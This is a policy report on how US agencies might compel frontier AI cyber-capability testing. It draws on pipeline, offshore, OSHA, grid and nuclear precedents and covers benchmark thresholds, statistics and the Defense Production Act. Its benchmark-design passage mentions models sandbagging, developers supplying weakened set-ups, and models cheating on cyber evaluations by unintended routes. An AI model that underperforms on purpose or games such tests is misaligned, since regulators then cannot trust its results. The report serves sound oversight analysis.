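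The board may do little to restrain TSA. All its members belong to the executive branch, and its chairman is the deputy secretary of TSA's parent department. The board ratified all ten pipeline directives and revisions listed in TSA's 2024 proposal. Still, the procedure requires senior officials from outside TSA to review an emergency measure within three months and take responsibility for ratifying it. The voluntary AI framework of 2026 has no comparable step because it contains no emergency measure to ratify.

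### The second directive and the industry's objections

On 19 July 2021, TSA issued a second directive that told companies how to protect themselves, whereas the first had mostly produced information. According to a September 2021 DHS notice, the new directive required companies to put specified protective measures in place, prepare a plan for keeping operations going during an attack, and have a third party review the design of their computer systems every year. TSA drew the specified measures from NIST guidelines and recent CISA alerts.

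The directive took effect on 26 July and was due to expire a year later. The oversight board discussed it in person on 4 August, agreed unanimously that it should be in place, and ratified it on 17 August.

Pipeline trade associations objected from the start that TSA had not consulted operators enough and that its measures were too prescriptive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). Companies run different equipment, so a measure that is sensible on one network might cause operational problems on another. Some members of Congress shared these concerns.

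Companies could propose alternative measures and ask TSA to approve them. TSA received more than 380 such requests after the second directive, an average of nearly four for each of the roughly 100 companies covered. These requests are strong evidence that the required measures were poorly suited to the companies. However, TSA said that no company had notified it of an operational disruption caused by a requirement.

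Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because TSA treated the details of the second directive as sensitive security information and did not publish them at first. It had a good reason, since attackers could use a list of compulsory defences to learn what to expect. An AI testing order would face the same problem, because a published test of hacking ability could help developers train models for the test or help others find dangerous uses.

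TSA repaired both directives in 2022. At the end of May it gave companies 24 hours instead of 12 to report an incident, and narrowed the definition of an incident. In July it rewrote the second directive to focus on "performance-based – rather than prescriptive" measures, as TSA (2022) put it. TSA now set the results that companies had to achieve and let them choose the methods:

- keep the pipeline's control systems working safely if the business computers fail, and the reverse;
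- keep unauthorised people out of critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously for threats;
- install security updates promptly, with priorities based on risk.

Each company had to get TSA's approval for an implementation plan showing how it would achieve these results. It also had to keep a response plan, practise it every year, and have a programme for assessing whether its defences worked. TSA made the revised directive public.

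The change gave companies more freedom but created more work for the agency. An inspector can check a fixed list of measures fairly easily, but has to understand a company's network to judge whether the company's own plan will achieve the required result. Some industry analysts doubted that TSA had enough staff with the right expertise. Officials would face the same difficulty under a performance-based AI rule, since they would have to judge each developer's argument that its model was safe enough.

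TSA also learned to consult companies. Before it issued a similar directive for railways in October 2022, it sent the industry a draft, invited comments and held technical meetings with the companies' cyber experts, none of which the law required. An agency with emergency powers can therefore still consult companies on its terms if it can wait a few weeks.

### Annual renewals and the unfinished rule

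TSA intended the directives as emergency measures but has renewed them repeatedly. DHS reports that TSA renewed the first series in May 2023 and the second that July. It renewed both again in May and July 2024, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives*. TSA's list of directives shows the next renewals under 3 May 2025. In January 2026 the agency was seeking approval to keep collecting information under the second series for three more years, from about 100 companies a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), so it evidently did not expect a permanent rule to replace the directives soon.

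Some in the industry complained that TSA was using emergency authority for what should be an ordinary regulation. TSA took its first formal step towards one on 30 November 2022, when it published an advance notice asking for ideas. Coyle, a specialist blogger on facility security, noted that the agency then expected to publish a proposed rule in May 2023. It published the proposal on 7 November 2024, about a year and a half late, and took comments until 5 February 2025.

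Outright opposition does not seem to have caused the delay. TSA received 35 responses to its advance notice, and the industry generally supported a regulation that built on the existing directives. Many praised the performance-based approach. Some thought voluntary measures were enough for now, and most of those who discussed outside assessors opposed making them compulsory, because of the cost. The industry had objected strongly to the 2021 terms but was broadly willing to accept a permanent version of the 2022 terms.

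The scope of the rule is a better explanation. It would cover railways, public transport and some bus companies as well as pipelines, about 293 operators in all. TSA estimated the cost at $2.16 billion over ten years, including $580 million for 115 pipeline facilities and systems, or about $5 million each. An agency that imposes costs like these through ordinary rulemaking has to explain them and answer objections, which the emergency power had allowed TSA to put off.

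TSA had still not finalised the rule in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thought the Trump administration's drive to reduce regulation could delay the rule further or change its scope. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists three actions TSA planned for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, and the pipeline rule is not one of them. The department planned to complete 24 deregulatory actions that year and none that count as regulatory under the president's deregulation order.

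Other agencies in the same department have had mixed results. The Coast Guard published a final cybersecurity rule for ships and ports in January 2025. CISA has been slower, even though a 2022 law told it to require incident reports from critical industries and set a deadline of October 2025 for the rule. By June 2026 it had not finalised that rule either. CISA's job is much harder, because its rule would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations rather than 100 pipeline companies. Even so, administrative action produced a reporting requirement much faster than the statute did. Pipeline operators had to start reporting incidents three weeks after the Colonial attack, while most other critical industries were still waiting for a rule five years later.

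### The four intervals

| Interval | Pipeline directives |
|---|---|
| Incident to binding text | 19 days from Colonial's announcement to the first directive, and 72 days to the second |
| Binding text to required compliance | One day for incident reports, eight for naming a coordinator and 31 for the gap analysis |
| Temporary measure to permanent rule | About three years and five months to a proposal, with no final rule after five years |
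| Time until expiry or annulment | The first directive had a one-year life, but TSA was still renewing the series almost four years after issuing it |

The 31-day figure is an uncertain guide to AI testing, because the first directive's nearest equivalent to a test was a gap analysis that companies carried out themselves. Independent review of their systems came only with the second directive. If a compulsory AI test means that somebody other than the developer examines the model, 72 days is the fairer figure for the first interval.

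The long third interval also did less harm than one might expect. Companies had binding duties throughout, and TSA corrected its worst mistakes within about a year, much faster than if every change had needed notice and comment. The drawback was uncertainty, because a pipeline operator planning a ten-year investment had to work from requirements that expired every year and were issued under a power that a new administration could decline to use.

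### What TSA had that CAISI lacks

CAISI could not have issued anything like TSA's May 2021 directive. A statute let TSA regulate pipeline security, and another provision let it do so in an emergency. No statute lets CAISI turn its voluntary agreements into orders.

TSA also already knew which operators to regulate. The 2007 law had required it to work with the 100 most critical ones, so after the attack it could notify them without first debating who counted as critical. CAISI has no such list, only the companies that chose to sign agreements. The June 2026 executive order includes a process for identifying covered frontier models, but that process does not require anyone to undergo testing.

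Finally, TSA could penalise companies that disobeyed, while CAISI cannot fine a developer that withdraws from its agreement.

CAISI would not necessarily need all these powers itself. Parfomak and Jaikaran describe CISA as having more extensive cybersecurity capabilities than TSA. TSA therefore supplied the legal authority, while CISA received the incident reports and gave technical help. Similarly, another agency with the right enabling statute could order AI developers to submit their models, and CAISI could test them.

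## Turning standards and benchmarks into legal requirements

An agency with the power to order AI tests would still have to specify the tests, and it could save time by adopting an existing document. In 2021, TSA told pipeline operators to compare their practices with its earlier guidelines, though it only required them to report the gaps. Requiring companies to follow a voluntary document is harder, because such documents are usually written for readers who are expected to use their own judgement.

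### Incorporation by reference, step by step

The usual American method is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation makes a published document binding by naming a specific edition of it. One sentence in a regulation can make hundreds of pages binding in this way. According to the handbook of the Office of the Federal Register (2023), the method lets agencies meet their duty to publish their rules by referring to material already published elsewhere.

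The agency first chooses an edition of the publication. Federal regulations (eCFR) require it to give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and to tell readers that the publication is a requirement. Approval covers only that edition. If later editions became binding automatically, a private committee could change the law without input from the agency or the public.

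People also have to be able to read the document. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the agency must file a copy with the Office of the Federal Register, whose director decides whether to approve the incorporation. The office's 2014 rule, *Incorporation by Reference*, added that agencies must explain what they did to make the material reasonably available. Many standards bodies own the copyright in their documents and charge for them, so a small company may have to buy the standards it must follow.

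The agency then has to turn recommendations into requirements. In October 2010 the federal offshore drilling regulator tried to do this for dozens of standards at once. Its interim final rule provided that if an incorporated document "uses the word should, it means must". NOIA, an offshore industry association, published comments objecting that this would make more than 14,000 discretionary provisions in 80 American Petroleum Institute (API) standards mandatory. Companies argued that some of the provisions would conflict with one another and that others would be impossible to comply with.

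The regulator's successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), deleted the sentence in August 2012. In *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2012), BSEE called some of the industry's examples overstated but accepted that the sentence could look too broad. It still held that companies must comply with an incorporated document unless the regulation provides otherwise. An AI agency would do better to review the guidance clause by clause and decide which recommendations every developer can follow.

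Voluntary standards have no inspectors or fines, so the regulation also has to specify who checks compliance and what happens to a company that fails.

Finally, somebody has to keep the reference up to date. The interim rule of October 2010 adopted the first edition of an API standard on cementing wells. Eight weeks later, API published a second edition that incorporated lessons from the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the accident that had prompted the rule. BSEE adopted the second edition in August 2012, and it became binding that October, 22 months after its publication. Until then, the law still required companies to follow the first edition.

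A delay like that would do much more damage in AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, tasks would become about 26 times as long in 22 months. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, but two models released after the February estimate were well ahead of the trend. Unlike a cement standard, a fixed edition of an AI test also ages because developers can train a model on it once it is published.

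### Workplace standards adopted in bulk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let OSHA skip most of this work. For two years after the Act took effect in April 1971, OSHA could adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" without ordinary rulemaking. Consensus standards came from bodies such as the American National Standards Institute, whose procedures had already given the affected industries a chance to object.

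OSHA published its first large package of standards on 29 May 1971, about a month after the Act took effect, whereas each later standard usually took years.

The package included many provisions that nobody would have chosen to make law, such as one on the shape of toilet seats. OSHA revoked more than 900 provisions in 1978, after years of ridicule. The shortcut also let OSHA adopt standards only as written. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one standard because OSHA had changed "should" to "shall" when adopting it, a change that required the ordinary procedure.

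Some of the standards in the package also became outdated. OSHA's exposure limits for several hundred chemicals came largely from a list that workplace health specialists drew up in 1968. In 1989 OSHA tried to update the limits in a single rule, but a court annulled it in 1992, and most of the old limits still apply.

Congress could give an AI agency a similar start-up period. It worked for OSHA because many detailed standards already existed for things like ladders and machine guards, but an AI agency would find far fewer to adopt.

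### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. On 15 October the offshore regulator, then the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), published a rule making API's Recommended Practice 75 compulsory. This rule was separate from the interim rule published the day before, which contained the "should means must" sentence. Recommended Practice 75 describes a safety management system under which a company analyses hazards, controls changes to equipment, trains staff, investigates accidents and audits itself.

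The rule came 178 days after the explosion, which looks fast for notice and comment because the agency had done most of the work beforehand. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) traces the rule to a call for ideas in May 2006 and a proposal in June 2009. The comment period closed seven months before the explosion, and the full process took nearly four and a half years from the call for ideas.

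The accident may have affected the rule's content as well as its timing. The 2009 proposal concentrated on four parts of the API document, while the final rule covered all 13. BOEMRE's *SEMS Fact Sheet* says that the agency continued to analyse the proposal after the explosion and agreed with commenters who wanted it to go further.

Most commenters wanted the system to stay voluntary, and they pointed out that as recently as 2003 the agency itself had judged the voluntary programme to be performing well. BOEMRE answered with participation figures. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 per cent of offshore production reported having such a system, but by 2006 the figure was about 60 per cent. In 2009 only 54 per cent of operators had one, and some of those systems covered only part of the API document. The 2009 figure counts companies rather than production, so it does not show a further fall.

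BOEMRE also added the enforcement that the API document lacked. Companies had to send the agency their audit reports. BOEMRE could issue a notice of non-compliance, seek civil penalties where a breach threatened people or the environment, and in serious cases bar a company from operating offshore. Operators had until November 2011 to set up their systems. BOEMRE estimated that building a system from scratch would cost $147,000 for an operator with little offshore activity and $365,000 for one with a moderate amount. The most active operators already had systems.

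The agency could adopt the whole document partly because most of it concerns procedures. The document requires a company to analyse hazards, for example, but does not set the pressure that a particular well must withstand. Such a standard is easy to apply to different companies, but a company can satisfy it on paper and still drill a dangerous well.

### The 90-day order to the electricity industry

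On 16 April 2013 attackers damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took 27 days, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC acknowledges physical security risks to bulk power system* (2014). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, took no immediate regulatory action. In February 2014 its former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, described the attack in press interviews, and four senators wrote to ask whether the grid was safe. The law firm Van Ness Feldman describes FERC's 7 March order as a quick response to this attention.

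Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts reliability standards and FERC approves them. FERC gave NERC 90 days, until 5 June, to submit the standard. NERC's *Project 2014-04 Physical Security* records that its board adopted a text on 13 May and that NERC filed it on 23 May.

The standard requires owners of important substations to identify the critical ones, assess the threats to them and adopt a security plan. An outside party reviews each step. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the standard on 20 November 2014, about 19 months after the attack and eight and a half months after the order. NERC spent less than a third of those eight and a half months drafting it.

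FERC objected to one word, "widespread", which the standard used to describe the harm that would make a substation critical. FERC found that the word left unclear what companies had to do, how they would do it and how anyone would enforce it. It told NERC to remove the word or propose another solution, and NERC's board adopted a revised standard in May 2015.

FERC's approach is attractive for AI because technical experts write the standards, while a public body sets the deadline and can send them back. But it depends on a legal relationship that FERC and NERC already had. The AI developers who signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026 agreed to meet and set standards, but no US agency has comparable power to impose a 90-day deadline on them.

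### The nuclear guidelines that stayed voluntary

An accident and an existing document may still not be enough to produce a legal requirement. In the 1990s, the US nuclear industry voluntarily adopted severe-accident management guidelines, which tell operators what to do once reactor fuel has begun to melt. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that plants had the guidelines but differed in how well they maintained them and trained staff to use them. In July 2011, an NRC task force recommended that the commission make the guidelines compulsory.

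The NRC's staff put the requirement into a draft rule in 2015, and the commissioners removed it that August. The main obstacle was the "backfit" rule, which restricts new demands on existing plants. Unless a measure is necessary for adequate protection of the public, it must increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Core-melting accidents are so rare that the calculated benefit of better guidelines was small. The industry promised to keep its guidelines current, and the NRC said its inspectors would look at them. The commission did make other measures compulsory after Fukushima, including backup equipment for cooling reactors.

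BOEMRE argued for compulsion because many offshore companies had no safety management system. The NRC had a weaker case because every nuclear plant already had the guidelines, so it could credit a new rule only with the improvement that compulsion would add. AI developers with CAISI agreements could similarly argue that compulsory testing would add little to what they already do voluntarily. Supporters of a mandate could reply that a voluntary promise is weakest when a company most wants to break it, but the benefit of preventing this is difficult to quantify in a cost-benefit analysis.

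### Which AI documents are ready

A document is ready to become a legal requirement if an inspector could read it, examine a company or a model, and say whether the company had complied.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, was not written to be a legal requirement. For instance, organisations that follow it should show that a system is valid and reliable, but they decide how to measure this and how much is enough. An agency therefore could not sensibly fine a developer for violating the framework.

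CAISI's evaluations are more exact. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how often the Chinese model Kimi K3 and other models turned a known software flaw into a working attack, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. An agency could adopt a method like this but would have to add a pass mark and consequences for failing, because the assessment only compares models.

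The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is closer to being ready for use as a legal requirement. It sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, its binding provisions are worded with "shall", and auditors already certify companies against it. An agency could adopt it much as BOEMRE adopted Recommended Practice 75. But auditors would check the company's procedures, so a certified company could still release a model that is very good at hacking. The harmonised standards that European bodies are writing for the EU's AI Act have a different legal role.

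Developers' own safety frameworks set thresholds for models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. These criteria describe a real ability, but it is unclear how many systems count as "many" and who decides whether a target is hardened. FERC's objections to "widespread" apply almost word for word. OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. A company can reasonably take precautions because of that uncertainty, but it is a poor basis for a fine.

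The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is probably the closest to a testable requirement, since it is meant to measure models against a threshold. Because it is secret, an agency could not use ordinary incorporation by reference, which requires a publication that affected people can obtain. The agency might instead put the requirement in an order to named developers whose staff have security clearance, since federal law allows it to enforce an unpublished requirement against someone who has actual and timely notice of its terms. But a new company could not know in advance whether its model was likely to be covered.

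ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore be used fairly soon to support a duty to manage risk, but an agency would have to finish developing the testing requirements itself before it could impose a duty to test models.

### What a benchmark needs before it has legal consequences

The threshold has to specify what officials are counting. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both models would have met a threshold of completing at least half the steps on average, but neither would have met a threshold of finishing the whole attack in at least half its attempts.

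To make a test repeatable, the rule must specify the questions, the version of the model, the software tools it can use, whether its safeguards are on, and how much computing it can use. A legal threshold would mean little without that computing limit, because results can improve when a model is allowed more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and recent models were still improving at that limit.

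Officials also need to make an adequate effort to bring out the model's abilities. An AI developer whose model scores high on a hacking test may face delays or extra duties, whereas carmakers want their cars to do well in crash tests. The developer therefore has a reason to supply a weak set-up or a version of the model that gives up easily. The model itself might also hold back, which is called sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. An agency could set a minimum level of effort in the rule, and it should let officials use their own tools as well as the developer's.

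If a model has seen the test in training, its score may reflect memory rather than skill. A developer that wanted a low score could also train the model to fail those particular tasks. The remedy for both is to keep the actual tasks secret and replace them regularly, while publishing the method, the threshold and some sample tasks. Even when the tasks are secret, a model can reach the answer by a route the designers did not intend. AISI found such cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so somebody has to read the records of successful runs before counting them.

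Developers need a way to appeal, because tests go wrong. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a mistake in the router settings of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, let models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI itself disclosed the mistake. A developer facing a ban on release would want the test records, a repeat of the test on a corrected network, and a decision from someone who had not run the original test. The appeal would have to be quick, since a developer can lose a good part of its lead in a month.

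### Six successes in ten runs

Suppose a rule imposes extra duties on any model that breaks into a standard test network in more than 50 per cent of attempts. Officials run a new model ten times and it succeeds six times, or 60 per cent, so it seems to exceed the threshold.

Ten runs are too few to establish reliably whether a model's true success rate is above 50 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures would be equally likely. Of these, 386 contain six or more successes, so the model would score at least six about 38 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent would do so about 17 per cent of the time. The test also errs in the other direction, because a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would score five or fewer, and fall outside the rule, about 37 per cent of the time.

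Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. For six successes in ten, the exact interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. The rule has to specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval | Covered if the score is above 50%? | Covered only if the whole interval is above 50%? | Covered unless the whole interval is below 50%? |
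|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–45% | No | No | No |
| 3 | 7–65% | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | 26–88% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | 56–100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ for every score from two to eight. One version favors the developer when the result is uncertain, and the other favors the public. The legislature or the agency should make this political choice openly rather than leave it to whoever writes up the results.

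More runs would reduce the uncertainty. Sixty successes in 100 runs give an interval of about 50 to 70 per cent, which still just touches the threshold, while 120 in 200 give about 53 to 67 per cent. The extra runs need not cost much. A typical attempt on Zero Energy by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 200 attempts would cost about $34,000. Checking 200 long records for cheating might cost more. More runs would not correct for a faulty router, because the same fault would affect every run.

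### How quickly models overtook AISI's tests

AISI's results from 2026 show how little time a regulator might have to set a threshold. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but under the simple 50 per cent rule it would have moved the model from exempt to covered. Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime, so a rule that required testing only once per named model would have missed the change.

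AISI had warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. It built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for its protected systems, and had to obtain the administrator's scrambled password for the research section. They received no guidance beyond this goal.

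AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a technical fault stopping its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95 per cent interval of about 74 to 100 per cent, which is entirely above a 50 per cent threshold. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that AISI had expected the test to hold out "for a lot longer". The median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five hours in that headline.

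The conditions were easier than those in a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The router mistake also helped the models, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. The results are good evidence of a large jump in ability between models, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a particular bank or power company.

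In under eight months, the best models had gone from occasionally defeating a weak network to reliably defeating a hardened one. BOEMRE took 16 months to turn its proposal for offshore safety management into a final rule. At that speed, an AI agency that proposed The Last Ones as its legal test in April 2026 would finish the rule in August 2027.

A threshold that many models cross is still useful if regulators want to identify a dangerous ability, because all of those models have it. If regulators want to single out the few most capable models, they need to keep raising the threshold. The regulation could define the ability in general terms, such as taking over a hardened network without human help, and set a procedure for replacing the test that measures it. The agency could then publish a draft test and take comments for a few weeks or, as FERC did, give a technical body 90 days to write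 one. It would need a statute that allowed this.

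## United States laws that could be used to compel AI testing

To require AI testing after an incident, an agency would have to rely on a statute that Congress passed for another purpose, such as controlling exports or supplying an army. Several of these statutes apply to AI companies, but most give the government only part of what a testing scheme needs.

A complete scheme needs four powers:

1. to demand information, so that a developer has to answer questions, report incidents or hand over the results of tests it has already run;
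2. to require a test, so that officials or an outside evaluator get a working model to examine;
3. to delay or stop a release while the test goes on, or because of its result;
4. to punish a developer that refuses.

An agency with only the first power learns nothing about dangers the developer never looked for.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The original Act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. That power might have been the simplest way for the government to obtain an AI model. Titles I, III and VII remain.

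The president can use the Defense Production Act only for "national defense", but Congress has broadened that term to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The term plausibly covers a model that could shut down a power grid, and this would be easier to argue after a model had done so.

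Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its strongest powers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the president can move a government order to the front of a company's queue. Agencies do this regularly. It would achieve little for AI testing, because officials can already buy access to models that are on sale, and the models they most need to test are not on sale yet.

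Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of the president's choosing. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by the legal research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. LawAI considered such a use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

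LawAI also wrote that nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Rozenshtein, however, says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. He is right about at least the Trump administration. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to hold exports of masks and gloves at the border until it decided whether the country needed them, which is the closest the government has come to using the DPA to hold a product back pending review.

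The Congressional Research Service lists scarcity among the findings the president must make before using Title I of the Defense Production Act. Masks were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic, and chips might also qualify. A finished AI model would be hard to call scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things that national defence needs. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million going to a gas pipeline and up to $50 million to an electricity transmission line project. The government could make testing a condition of this funding, but that would have little effect on a developer that did not need the money.

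Section 705 of Title VII lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and also covers the inspection of premises and property. A lawyer might stretch this to cover AI testing by arguing that a model is property and that running it through a hacking test is an inspection. No court has considered that argument. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements, with the president's approval, that give them a defence against antitrust claims. The signatories of the Joint Commitment might want that protection because they are competitors planning to meet and set standards together, but section 708 would not let anyone force them to sign.

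Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under section 705 faces a fine of at most $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

The Defense Production Act's most immediate problem is that most of it expires on 11 December 2026. Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 but has also let it lapse, most recently in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a few sections never expire, including section 708, which covers voluntary agreements. If Congress does not renew the Act by 11 December, the government could still approve those agreements but could not use the Act to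 compel contracts or information.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill to extend the Act to 2031, but by August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also allow the Title I power to prioritize government orders to be used only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might not matter much after a serious AI incident, since the president could declare a national emergency.

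### President Biden's reporting requirement

The US government has tried once to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to impose an AI oversight duty. In October 2023, Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks). Until Commerce chose its own definition, the duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

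Companies had to tell the government about their training runs and the security around them, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and how their models performed in red-team tests. Section 4.2 asked for test results but gave officials no right to examine a model themselves, so a developer that had run few tests would have had little to report. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made the section sound stronger than it was by writing of "testing and reporting requirements". Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) more accurately described a duty to disclose.

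Commerce said on social media that by 29 January 2024, three months after the order, it had begun requiring reports. It published no details, and about six months later LawAI still could not find a proposed rule or any public description of what companies had to send.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed the rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Companies would have to notify BIS every quarter if they had carried out or planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or had acquired a large enough computing cluster. BIS would then send them questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, which they would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. The comment period closed on 11 October.

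BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty less than 15 months after Biden signed the order. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which revoked other AI policies that he regarded as barriers to innovation and directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order.

Critics had attacked the legal basis of the Biden order's reporting requirement from the start. Some argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction. LawAI found this dubious, and the text of section 705 supports LawAI because it lets the president collect information without ordering anyone to produce anything. A better objection was that Commerce had mostly used section 705 for surveys of an industry at a single point in time, while the Biden order required reports indefinitely. President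 George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that even the ordinary peacetime surveys intruded on American business. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

The reporting duty ended for political reasons. Section 705 was still in force when the duty was revoked, and the new president could have used it to keep requiring the reports. A final rule would have made revocation slower, since repealing a rule ordinarily takes another round of notice and comment, but it would not have guaranteed that the duty stayed in place. In January 2025 BIS issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

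### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

The Trump administration later threatened to use the DPA much more aggressively than Biden had. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth said he might invoke the DPA to compel the company to supply its technology anyway.

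Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on a model rather than more safety testing, but the legal question is nearly the same. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, and that the outcome would depend on whether the government wanted an existing product on new terms or a new product. The Act's allocation language might cover an order to supply Claude without the contractual restrictions. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a product Anthropic does not make. By default, Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply.

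An order to hand over a model for testing would raise the same problem, because no developer sells unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Government lawyers could reply that developers already give CAISI such models voluntarily, so the service exists and the order only makes it compulsory. That argument would make the companies that had cooperated the easiest to compel, which might discourage other companies from signing.

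Title I was never tested. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did not give in and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted that this designation looked odd alongside the use of Title I, since the designation treats the company as a danger to national defence and Title I would treat it as essential.

He also pointed out that Hegseth's threat only had to be credible enough to change a company's behaviour, whether or not he could win in court. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. An administration that wanted testing could use the DPA as a threat in the same way, though this would work only as long as it kept up the pressure.

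### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists more than 3,000 controlled items under its Export Administration Regulations. An "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, which matters to AI companies because they employ and serve many foreigners.

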